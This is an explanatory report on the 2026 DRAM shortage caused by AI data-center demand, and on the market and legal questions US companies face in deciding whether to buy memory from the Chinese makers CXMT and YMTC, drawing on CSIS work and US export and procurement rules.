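# The November 2026 CSIS report on the risks of buying Chinese memory chips

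## The memory shortage and China's two main memory makers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a report by Lauryn Williams on the risks of Chinese memory chips, on 19 November 2026. The report is about US companies that struggle to get enough conventional DRAM, the standard working memory in phones, laptops and cars. These companies must weigh their short-term need against longer-term considerations when deciding whether to buy from Chinese makers.

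The companies face this choice because AI data centers now take most, or nearly most, of the world's memory chips. How long they will face it depends on how the shortage arose and how soon existing suppliers can add enough capacity to end it.

### DRAM, HBM and NAND flash

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a processor is currently using and loses it when the power goes off. Conventional DRAM means the standard chips used in consumer products, industrial products and ordinary servers. DDR5 is the current generation, and the older DDR4 is still common in PCs.

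High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked and wired together, and it sits directly beside an AI processor. The stacking lets the processor fetch data faster and with less energy. NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, so it is used for storage in solid-state drives, memory cards and phones.

### How AI demand leaves less conventional DRAM

A memory factory makes its chips on silicon wafers, and its equipment can process only a limited number each month. HBM and conventional DRAM compete for those wafers. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Micron executive's figure that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as conventional DRAM, because of the extra stacking and bonding steps.

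Suppose a factory can make 300 units of conventional DRAM. If it moves a third of its wafers to HBM for AI buyers, it makes about 33 units of HBM and 100 fewer units of conventional DRAM. According to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an explainer that Williams wrote in mid-2026, a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027. At a ratio of three to one, the wafers used for that memory could instead yield about 1,150 gigabytes of conventional DRAM, enough for some 70 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

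Suppliers have made this switch willingly because HBM has earned them higher margins. The three main suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, all acknowledge that their strategies favor HBM. According to CSIS, SK Hynix, Nvidia's primary supplier, has moved furthest, and its profit margins have risen as a result. AI customers also sign multiyear contracts at prices that a laptop brand cannot match.

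Higher margins on HBM probably explain the start of the shortage better than its present state. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce that HBM4, a recent generation of HBM, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs cost $28 in November 2026, or $3.50 per gigabit. The comparison is rough, because DDR4 is an aging part that is also scarce, and older production lines fit fewer bits on a wafer. Still, if HBM needs close to three times the wafer space per bit, a supplier may no longer earn more from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of conventional DRAM. Long contracts with the largest customers may now be a stronger reason than margins for suppliers to keep using wafers for HBM.

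Data centers add to the shortage by buying conventional DRAM as well as HBM, for the ordinary servers that stand alongside the AI processors. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which summarizes TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, attributes that quarter's rise in contract prices mainly to North American cloud companies. They had already closed multiyear agreements and then placed additional orders for RDIMMs, the memory modules used in servers. Laptop makers therefore lose supply to data centers both when factories give wafers to HBM and when cloud companies bid for the remaining conventional chips. Competition for conventional chips would continue even if the shift toward HBM stopped.

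CSIS, citing "some estimates", puts data centers' share of all memory chips produced in 2026 at 50 to 70 percent, and Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China’s CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) gives 70 percent. Both figures cover all types of memory, so neither shows exactly how much conventional DRAM is left for other buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) measures spending rather than output. It estimates that DRAM and NAND flash make up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027. Since TrendForce also expects that spending to grow by half in 2027, the cloud companies' memory bill would more than double in a year.

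### Prices in late 2026

Large manufacturers buy memory in bulk at negotiated contract prices. Smaller buyers and traders pay spot prices for immediate delivery, and these prices move sooner and more sharply than contract prices. In late 2026, the two were moving in different directions.

The latest monthly contract prices as of early December are the November averages from the price tracker DRAMeXchange, which *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 3 December. The table shows them beside TrendForce's forecasts for the fourth quarter, which runs to the end of December. Eight gigabits (Gb) make a gigabyte.

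| Product | Kind of price | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 DRAM for PCs, 8Gb | Contract | November 2026 | $28.00, up 1.8% on October | DRAMeXchange, in Ehsan |
| NAND flash for memory cards and USB drives, 128Gb | Contract | November 2026 | $28.20, down 8.0% on October | DRAMeXchange, in Ehsan |
| Conventional DRAM | Contract, forecast | October–December 2026 | Up 10–15% on the third quarter | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
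| All DRAM, including HBM | Contract, forecast | October–December 2026 | Up 15–20% on the third quarter | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| All NAND flash | Contract, forecast | October–December 2026 | Up 8–13% on the third quarter | TrendForce, in Ehsan |
| NAND flash wafer, 512Gb | Spot | Mid-October to early December 2026 | Down about 20% | Ehsan |

The $28 for PC memory is a record. Rojas counted 19 monthly gains in a row by October, but Ehsan and Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), a Korean report, both counted eight by November. Rojas reports that the chip costs more than twice what it did a year earlier. The rise is steeper for the market as a whole. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year before, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher.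 Revenue per unit shipped was therefore roughly four and a half times as high, although some of that increase must come from a shift toward more expensive products, including HBM.

Prices are now rising much more slowly. TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 10 to 15 percent in the fourth. According to Evertiq, TrendForce expects the smaller increase because price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy, and because PC and phone makers are close to the most they can absorb. Neither reason involves more chips reaching the market, so the slowdown is not a sign that supply has caught up.

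The spot market offers better evidence that the peak is near. 서 (2026), in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*, reported on 18 November that DRAM spot prices were weakening, especially for DDR4. Sellers were cutting prices to clear stock, and buyers were holding off, hoping for further cuts. Contract prices tend to follow spot prices after a delay, as they did for NAND flash. In November, the contract price of the NAND part in the table fell for the first time in 23 months.

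### Why the three main suppliers cannot expand quickly

Samsung took 37.8 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent, for a total of about 87 percent, according to TrendForce's figures in Evertiq. CSIS gives the three firms 95 percent of global supply, which looks somewhat high beside these numbers. Smaller Taiwanese makers such as Nanya and Winbond have filled gaps the leaders leave in the supply of older products, and their revenue grew by half or more in a single quarter. But Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, another Taiwanese firm, together still account for only about 3 percent of the market.

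More output on the scale that buyers want requires new factories, and a memory factory takes years to plan, permit and build. CSIS gives the following timetable:

- Micron is building two factories in Idaho, which will open in 2027 at the earliest, and plans another in New York. The US government has awarded it more than $6 billion for the three. Less than 2 percent of Micron's memory output currently comes from the United States.
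- SK Hynix plans new facilities in the United States and South Korea, which are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027.
- Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new factories in South Korea, two apiece, over the coming years.

A new factory also takes time to supply chips in quantity after it opens, because the manufacturer has to install and tune the equipment and customers then have to test the chips. This may be why Deloitte, in an estimate Rojas cites, expects no meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030, at least two years after the first Idaho plant could open.

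Suppliers also have reason to be cautious, because a factory built to meet peak demand may open during a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), another CSIS publication, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the present boom.

It is unclear whether the supply of conventional DRAM will grow in the meantime. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as suppliers add capacity and move to denser processes. Such a large fall in total output is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figures, but Han's sources may have meant the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements, in which case both could be right.

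Most forecasters expect DRAM prices to start falling in 2028. TrendForce expects quarterly increases in conventional DRAM prices to shrink through 2027, from 5–10 percent in the first quarter to 0–5 percent in the third and fourth. Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8–31 percent higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce's central scenario has the first broad decline in the first quarter of 2028. Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the 2027 DRAM shortage to be the worst in more than 15 years and average prices to fall only in 2028. Counterpoint is more optimistic and expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027.

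The suppliers are more pessimistic. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and says the company has already sold 75 percent of its 2027 output. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned of the worst shortage in the industry's history, with demand still exceeding supply in 2030. Their views deserve weight because they see the order books, but they also benefit when customers believe they must sign long contracts now. For a US manufacturer deciding at the end of 2026, it seems reasonable to plan for at least another year of expensive conventional DRAM and to treat 2028 as uncertain.

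### Who pays

The large cloud companies also pay high prices, but they can afford them and get priority. The shortage mainly hurts companies that put conventional DRAM into consumer and industrial products. According to CSIS, DRAM makes up as much as 30 percent of the input costs of a smartphone or laptop.

PC makers passed the cost on early. Heading into 2026, Dell expected to raise its prices by 15 to 20 percent, and Lenovo said it would charge more for laptops. The Wire China's *Amid a global memory chip supply crunch, is China the answer?* (2026) reported in May that HP had also raised prices. Some manufacturers have begun putting outdated components into new machines, according to Semafor.

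Apple waited longer than other phone makers to raise prices. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, warned in April that memory costs would increasingly hurt the business. When Apple raised the prices of new products in June, Cook said the company had tried to shield its customers but the situation had become "unsustainable". Samsung is better placed because it makes memory for its own phones.

Telecoms equipment and cars use far less memory per dollar of product, but their makers have fewer ways to deal with the shortage. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, has reported higher costs for its base stations. Carmakers have to test each part for months before accepting it from a new supplier, so for now they depend on their existing suppliers. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has pressed the Commerce Department on the car industry's behalf. Nine trade associations have also written to the Treasury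 and Commerce secretaries, warning of higher prices for American households and disruption to car and medical device production.

It is uncertain how much of this buyers will tolerate. The retailer Best Buy reported that customers were still buying laptops at the higher prices, while some analysts expected PC shipments to fall in 2026. Later evidence gave the analysts' forecast more support. Ehsan describes PC makers that, by November, had excess inventory and were buying less memory and choosing lower-specification chips.

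### CXMT and YMTC

Two Chinese companies could in principle fill part of the gap. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world. It supplies the Chinese technology company Huawei. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's leading maker of NAND flash, and its share of the world market is rising.

CXMT matters more here because it makes DRAM, the product in short supply. A laptop maker cannot use flash in place of DRAM, so YMTC could double its flash output without easing a DRAM shortage. NAND flash also had a shortage, and the price of the memory-card chip in the table above rose about 14-fold between January 2025 and September 2026. But Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce now expects an oversupply in 2027, because Chinese cloud companies are cutting their orders for solid-state drives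 by more than US companies are adding.

No Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026), so CXMT has had much less opportunity than the three main suppliers to divert wafers from conventional DRAM to AI memory. *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the country's memory makers as concentrating on the mature chips that cars, factory equipment and medical devices need, just as their US and Korean competitors move away from those chips.

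## What CSIS says about the choice facing US companies

This account of Williams's November report relies only on the two-sentence summary that CSIS published with it. The summary does not list the "longer-term considerations" that companies must weigh against their short-term needs, and it does not recommend a course of action.

A laptop maker has its own long-term reasons to hesitate over a Chinese supplier, such as the chance that a new US rule will cut off its supply. Other risks, such as national dependence on Chinese chips, fall mostly on the country as a whole, and a company comparing prices has little reason to consider them. If those risks are large, companies will buy more Chinese memory than is good for the country unless the government sets limits.

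### The options in Williams's July explainer

Williams had written about the same problem in July 2026, in the CSIS explainer on the memory crunch. There she dealt mainly with what industry and government could do about the shortage. Most of the options come from the nine trade associations that wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. They asked the government to:

- generate more memory chip capacity in the United States and allied countries
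- work toward trade deals that make supply chains more resilient
- ensure that consumer-facing companies get a share of existing capacity
- look again at funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing incentives
- address regulatory barriers that limit global supply

Most of these would take years to help. Even with CHIPS Act money and other federal support, the goal is for Micron to make 10 percent of its memory in the United States within the next decade. CSIS mentions one possible shortcut, in which memory makers partner with other chipmakers and convert their factories, but does not estimate how long a conversion would take.

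Sharing out existing capacity could work sooner, but it would not produce more chips, so data centers would lose whatever laptop makers and carmakers gained. In his letter, Senator Moreno asks the administration to put domestic demand for RAM first in its dealings with the three main suppliers. That would not necessarily help carmakers, because American data centers are part of domestic demand too.

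The request about regulatory barriers is the hardest to assess because CSIS does not specify which barriers the associations mean. They could include US restrictions on Chinese memory makers or slow permits for new factories.

### Apple's proposal and the objections to it

Buying Chinese memory is attractive because the factories already exist. Apple has been the most visible advocate of limited purchases, which it says could give makers of nonsensitive consumer electronics some short-term relief. According to CSIS, lawmakers have indicated that other, unnamed US technology companies are exploring the idea, and some outside analysts think the United States should seriously consider it.

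CXMT and YMTC are both on the 1260H List, the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's military. Williams describes China-only sourcing, in which US companies would put Chinese memory only in products they sell in China, as one proposed way to reduce concerns about cybersecurity and supply chain security. The proposal seems to address cybersecurity better than supply chain security. It would keep the chips out of devices sold in the United States, but a company that used them would still depend on a Chinese supplier for part of its output.

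The three main suppliers oppose both federal intervention in the shortage and opening the market to Chinese makers. They told the government that actions affecting prices or production capacity could "distort" the market and make the shortage worse. This objection is reasonable against a plan to redirect chips already promised to cloud companies, but less convincing against Chinese memory, which would add a competitor without overriding anyone's contract. The suppliers also profit from the shortage, so they would probably oppose a new competitor anyway.

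Williams does not take a side. She reports that experts want substantial further cost-benefit analysis before anyone judges the proposals, covering the economic and national security trade-offs and the effect on wider technological competition between the United States and China. She does not name the experts. She also does not estimate how many chips CXMT could supply to US companies, how much those companies would save, or how likely a security problem would be, though a cost-benefit analysis would need at least rough estimates of all three.

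The explainer relies mostly on company statements, letters to officials, and industry reports. These are good evidence of what each party wants, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if US companies bought Chinese memory, since most of the parties have money at stake. Judging by its subtitle, *Evaluating the Risks of Chinese Memory Chips*, the November report covers at least the risk side of the missing analysis.

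### What the shortage means for competition with China

In the July explainer for CSIS, Williams concludes that the shortage will probably have its largest immediate effect on the US economy, and that it could also make it harder for the US to compete with China in AI.

PC and phone makers have already passed price increases on to customers, which is good evidence for the first claim. Williams expects higher costs to also reduce access to computing power for smaller companies, universities and even governments. She cites concerns that expensive memory could slow the adoption of AI-enabled PCs through 2027 and do particular damage to the market for entry-level computers.

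The claim about AI leadership is harder to assess, because the companies that build the largest AI systems get priority. Williams's better argument for it is that relying heavily on South Korean suppliers exposes the US supply chain to trouble across the Pacific. Only one of the three main suppliers is American, and the other two are South Korean companies that she regards as trusted. A disruption in South Korea would affect both data centers and laptop makers.

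Buying Chinese memory would do little to reduce that exposure. CXMT would give laptop makers a fourth large source of DRAM, but one in the country the United States is competing with. CXMT does not yet make HBM in volume, so it could not replace the Korean companies as a supplier for AI processors. The case for buying from CXMT therefore depends mainly on the benefit to consumer and industrial manufacturers.

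### Other CSIS work on the shortage

Two other CSIS authors have written about the shortage with less attention to Chinese suppliers. Howell, in an article of 17 September 2026, notes the risk of later overcapacity and raises questions about investment and the resilience of US supply chains.

The risk of overcapacity affects the decision to buy from China, although the summary of Howell's article does not mention Chinese chips. Manufacturers need months to test a new supplier's memory, so a company that started now could finish as prices began to fall. Large US orders might also encourage CXMT to build factories that would keep producing after the shortage ended, making a later glut worse for Micron. But a company that waited for a glut would face at least another year of high prices, if current forecasts are right.

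CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a short article by Shruti Sharma, comes closer to a recommendation. Sharma calls for continued investment in memory factories and in advanced packaging, the assembly work that HBM requires. She also favors expanding domestic capacity and working with "trusted partners", whom she does not identify. She mentions Chinese producers only in a list of companies investing in new capacity and does not discuss whether US companies should buy from them. She puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15 billion to $20 billion. Such factories take years to open, so her proposals would help more with a future shortage than with the current one.

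Sharma relies more than Williams on market statistics. She reports that world memory sales rose nearly 79 percent in 2024, to $165 billion, and that forecasts for 2025 exceeded $223 billion. Higher prices can also raise revenue, so these figures alone do not show that chips are physically scarce. Her evidence of scarcity comes from reports that SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for major memory products.

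She also cites OpenAI's reported agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40 percent of world output, for its Stargate data center project. OpenAI may buy less. If suppliers build factories to meet such commitments and the orders fall short, they could end up with the overcapacity that Howell mentions.

In November 2026, CSIS also listed an event called *Understanding the Memory Chip Crunch & the Way Ahead*, which it described as a discussion of the causes of the shortage, its effects on the technology industry, and possible solutions from industry and government.

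### CSIS's funding from interested companies

CSIS takes money from companies on several sides of this dispute and discloses their names and roughly how much they give. The table, drawn from CSIS's *Corporations*, shows some of the donors with an interest in the memory market.

| Contribution | Chip companies and their suppliers | Companies that buy memory or products containing it |
|---|---|---|
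| $250,000 and up | Qualcomm | Amazon |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Samsung, SK Americas, ASML | Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Nvidia, Infineon, Semiconductor Industry Association | Meta, IBM, Toyota, Hyundai |
| $5,000–$49,999 | | Apple, General Motors, American Honda, Volkswagen |

Samsung and SK Americas, which belongs to the same South Korean group as SK Hynix, together gave at least $200,000, at least four times as much as Apple. Both groups oppose an opening to Chinese memory makers, while Apple is the best-known company in favor of one. Micron, CXMT, YMTC and the PC makers Dell, HP and Lenovo are not on the list.

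Some donors have mixed interests. Microsoft, for example, competes for memory as a cloud company, but it has also blamed the DRAM shortage for higher prices on its consumer products.

The list does not give years or link contributions to particular publications, so it does not show who, if anyone, paid for the work on memory chips. The July explainer does not obviously favor the Korean donors. Williams says plainly that the suppliers benefit from the shortage, and she gives Apple's argument as well as theirs. Sharma's preference for trusted partners suits Samsung and SK Hynix, but it is also a common position in US chip policy, and she could easily have reached it without donor influence.

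## What US rules allow companies to buy

A US company may currently buy standard memory chips from CXMT or YMTC and use them in products it sells to private customers in any country. Four sets of rules apply to the two Chinese companies, but none bans such a purchase. They restrict what companies may send to Chinese chipmakers and what the federal government may buy.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | CXMT | YMTC | Timing |
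|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H List | The Pentagon and its contractors | Defense contracts involving companies on the list | Yes | Yes | Latest update June 2026 |
| Entity List | Exporters of US goods, software and technology | Unlicensed exports to companies on the list | No | Yes | YMTC since 2022 |
| EAR 744.23 | The same exporters | Unlicensed exports for making advanced chips in China | Yes | Entity List already applies | In force |
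| Section 5949 | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Federal purchases of products containing the companies' chips | Yes | Yes | From 23 December 2027 |

### The 1260H List

The 1260H List is named after a section of the defense act for fiscal 2021. *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that a listing signals official concern about a company but leaves private firms free to trade with it.

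The legal consequences mainly concern defense contracts. Section 805 of the defense act for fiscal 2024 bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, it also bars the Pentagon from buying their goods through other sellers. Section 805 exempts components, and this exemption probably covers a memory chip inside a finished laptop.

The Pentagon first listed CXMT in January 2025, under the Biden administration. CXMT says it then spent more than a year supplying information and asking to be removed. In February 2026 the Pentagon published an update that omitted CXMT and YMTC, but withdrew it the same day. CSIS says the reasons for the brief removal are unexplained.

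Both companies were on the list again in June. That update covered 80 parent companies and 188 Chinese entities, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026). The Pentagon said it listed CXMT because the company was affiliated with two Chinese government bodies, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that holds the state's shares in companies.

### CXMT's lawsuit

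CXMT sued the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two other officials on 28 August 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), CXMT argues that the decision was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process. It also says the department never adequately explained why it relisted the company in June after the February notice.

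CXMT denies any affiliation with the Chinese military and says it makes its chips to ordinary industry specifications for civilian and commercial use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. This is a weak answer to the June listing, which relied on CXMT's government ties, because a company could sell only civilian chips and still have those ties.

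The complaint about missing reasons looks stronger. In August a federal appeals court partly overturned a ruling for the Pentagon against a drone maker on the same list, because the Pentagon had given no public rationale for its decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

*CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), a South China Morning Post article, cites Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, on recent rulings involving the drone maker DJI, the sensor maker Hesai and the biotech firm WuXi AppTec. Shi says judges have been willing to examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief. Shi expects CXMT's case to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough for the Pentagon to list a company. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, is suing over its own listing.

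The court does not appear to have issued any rulings in CXMT's case as of early December 2026. A win might lead only to a new listing with a fuller explanation. Even permanent removal from the 1260H List would leave the other restrictions on CXMT in place, because the export rules do not depend on the list and Section 5949 names CXMT directly. Removal would mainly help CXMT's reputation and its chances of finding US customers.

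### The Entity List and EAR 744.23

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover US goods, software and technology and some foreign products made with them. Anyone sending such items to a company on the Entity List needs a license. YMTC has been on the list since 2022, according to AppleMagazine. CXMT is not on it.

CXMT faces a different restriction, section 744.23 of the EAR, which depends on what the exported items will be used for. An exporter needs a license if it knows the items will help make advanced chips at a factory in China. In principle, this restriction could cover one CXMT factory but not another that makes only older chips. An Entity List entry is stricter because it applies to the named company whatever chips it makes.

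Both rules cover exports to the chipmaker. Buying a chip and bringing it into the United States is an import, so even YMTC's place on the Entity List does not prevent a US company from buying its flash memory. The rules do affect how much the two companies can make, because they limit their access to US equipment, parts and technical help.

### Standard and customized chips

Standard DRAM follows public specifications from JEDEC, an industry body, for features such as a chip's connections, voltage and timing. Public information generally falls outside US export controls. A laptop maker can therefore choose a DDR5 chip from a catalog, test samples and negotiate a price without giving CXMT any confidential technical information.

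A customized part usually requires the buyer to share more information with the chipmaker. If the buyer wants an unusual shape or a special connection to its own processor, the chipmaker needs drawings, test data or other details. Sending these abroad can count as exporting technology, even if nothing physical leaves the country.

According to Stanciuc, a US company needs a license before sharing product information with either CXMT or YMTC. The requirement for YMTC comes from the Entity List, while the one for CXMT probably comes from EAR 744.23, the only export rule CSIS mentions in connection with that company.

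The distinction between standard and customized parts is less clear during qualification, when a manufacturer tests a new supplier's part. Telling CXMT that a chip failed a test probably reveals little, but detailed advice on how to redesign the chip or improve the production process could require a license. Returning faulty chips from the United States to YMTC could also require a license, because the return is an export.

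### Section 5949 and federal purchases

Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023 comes closest to banning Chinese memory, but it applies only to federal purchases. It names CXMT, YMTC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, along with their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The details below come from *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a rule proposed by the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes common federal purchasing rules.

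From 23 December 2027, agencies could not buy electronic products or services that include the three companies' chips. The ban would be broader for critical systems, which are mainly those used for national security. For such a system, an agency could not buy a drone's control station if the drone contained a CXMT chip, even if the station itself had none. Systems for routine work such as payroll and personnel management do not count as critical, but the basic ban would still apply to the computers that run them.

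The ban's reach depends partly on decisions that officials had not yet made when the FAR Council published the proposal in February 2026. Section 5949 does not mention commercial products, so under general procurement law it would cover them only if the FAR Council determines in writing that it should. Off-the-shelf items need a separate determination by the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy. Both the Council and the Administrator intend to make these determinations. Without them, the ban would miss much of what agencies buy, including ordinary laptops, which are commercial, off-the-shelf products. The proposal also covers very small purchases, which procurement rules often exempt.

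Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in their products and certify that none are prohibited. If a seller did not know where a chip came from, it would have to ask its supplier to investigate and certify the answer. The seller could rely on that certificate in good faith and would not need an outside audit.

A contractor that later found or suspected a prohibited chip would have to report it within 72 hours. The statute allows up to 60 days, but the FAR Council chose the shorter period for security reasons. Prompt reporting would generally protect contractors from civil liability, but those that made or assembled the product themselves would also have to show a serious effort to find and remove the chips.

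Agencies could keep equipment they acquired before the ban and maintain it, including with replacement parts. Commercial products with no alternative source would have an extra year, until 23 December 2028. After that, an agency would need a waiver, which could last up to two years and be renewed.

To grant an ordinary waiver, an agency head would have to find that no compliant product was available when needed at US market prices or at a price that was not prohibitive, and that the waiver was unlikely to compromise critical national security interests. High memory prices alone would probably not justify a waiver while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were still selling compliant chips at the market price.

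The rule would also require certain contractors and subcontractors to tell their nonfederal customers if a product contained a prohibited chip. It would cover commercial IT and telecommunications services too, which gives a cloud company with federal customers a reason to keep CXMT memory out of the servers it uses for them.

The government estimates that compliance would cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Businesses would bear almost all of the cost. The law firm Wiley adds in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that some companies may have to redesign products to replace prohibited chips.

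### Three example purchases

Suppose a US laptop maker with no federal customers buys a standard CXMT chip for a model that it sells only in China, and shares no controlled technology. It needs no license and breaks no procurement rule. The same would be true if it sold the laptop to a shopper in Ohio. Current law therefore does not require companies to limit these chips to products sold in China, though they might accept that limit for political or security reasons.

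Keeping Chinese chips in a separate product line would still help a company comply with Section 5949. The law applies to what a company sells to the government, and it does not bar a company from federal sales just because it uses CXMT memory elsewhere. The company would need records showing which chips went into which products.

A phone maker might want CXMT to adapt a memory chip to a new phone. If that requires sharing controlled design information, the phone maker needs a license, which the Commerce Department could refuse. It would need the license even if it sold the phone only in China, because the license covers the information sent to CXMT.

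Apple may be able to avoid the problem. Its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that "there isn't a lot of customization" for memory, although Apple customizes many other iPhone parts. Stanciuc concludes from this that Apple would not need a license. That may be too strong, since even a small change could require sharing controlled information. Whether Apple needs a license depends on what its engineers would have to tell CXMT about a particular part.

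The last case is a desktop computer with a standard CXMT chip, sold to a federal agency for office work. Section 5949 does not prevent the sale in December 2026. From 23 December 2027, the proposed rule would prevent it because the buyer is a federal agency, unless an exception or waiver applied. A manufacturer that began testing CXMT memory now might have only a few months of federal sales before it had to change suppliers again.

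### Lutnick's opposition to Apple's plan

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told The Wall Street Journal on 14 August 2026 that the Trump administration was "not in favor" of Apple using Chinese memory. He said there had to be other ways to deal with the shortage, and that he had told Apple this "plainly."

The statement does not make it illegal to buy standard chips. Stanciuc argues that Lutnick has no way to stop such a purchase, which seems right under the current rules. But Lutnick's department decides on export licenses and plays a central part in adding companies to the Entity List. Apple would have reason to take his view seriously if it needed a license for a customized part or wanted CXMT to stay off the list.

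The administration could also write a new rule. In July, lawmakers asked Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory and to urge allied countries to do the same, according to *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026). One precedent is an early 2025 regulation that effectively kept most Chinese carmakers from selling passenger vehicles in the United States, on the grounds that sensitive driver data could reach China. Officials would need to make a separate case for memory chips.

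### Congress and other action since September

Congress has been considering further chip restrictions in the defense bill for fiscal 2027. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on the text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December, which the House had not yet voted on. The chip measures they describe deal with exports to China, and they do not mention a ban on buying Chinese memory. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long, so it could still contain a narrower provision on such purchases.

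The MATCH Act, the most relevant measure for CXMT, would push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Its original version treated every factory run by CXMT, YMTC and three other Chinese companies as a "covered facility", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

Under that version, the government would normally refuse licenses for equipment going to these factories. The restriction would also cover spare parts, repairs and technical support for machines already installed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. US companies could still buy the factories' chips, but CXMT and YMTC might have more trouble making them, especially as their machines aged.

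Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the defense bill is softer than the original. It would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. The provisions on CXMT's factories may also have changed, so the original bill is an uncertain guide to how much the new version would hurt CXMT's output.

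An earlier House version of the defense bill, passed on 22 July, included a ban on Pentagon purchases of noncommercial silicon carbide chips made in China, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Silicon carbide chips handle electrical power and are not memory, so the ban would not affect the main products of CXMT or YMTC.

In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for CXMT to be barred from the US market (Seyfferth, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, 2026). On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, but all were in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand (日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026).

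### The risk of later sanctions

A purchase that is lawful today could become difficult before the manufacturer recovers the cost of qualifying the chip. According to Akhter's *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026), Apple has sought government assurances that CXMT will not face future sanctions. Stanciuc says more specifically that Apple asked for a guarantee that CXMT would stay off the Entity List.

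The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List with little warning. Its November additions took effect the day it made them public. AppleMagazine, citing Reuters, reports that the government flagged CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies as security risks but has held off adding them to the list. Officials may therefore have done much of the preparation already, and CXMT's customers cannot count on the delay lasting.

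A listing would not by itself ban purchases from CXMT, as YMTC's position shows. But it could hurt CXMT's customers by making technical cooperation harder and cutting CXMT off from more US equipment and parts. CXMT might then deliver late or fail to move to newer kinds of memory. A direct import ban would be worse for a company that had already put CXMT chips in products for the US market, because the company might have to replace the chips or sell the products elsewhere.

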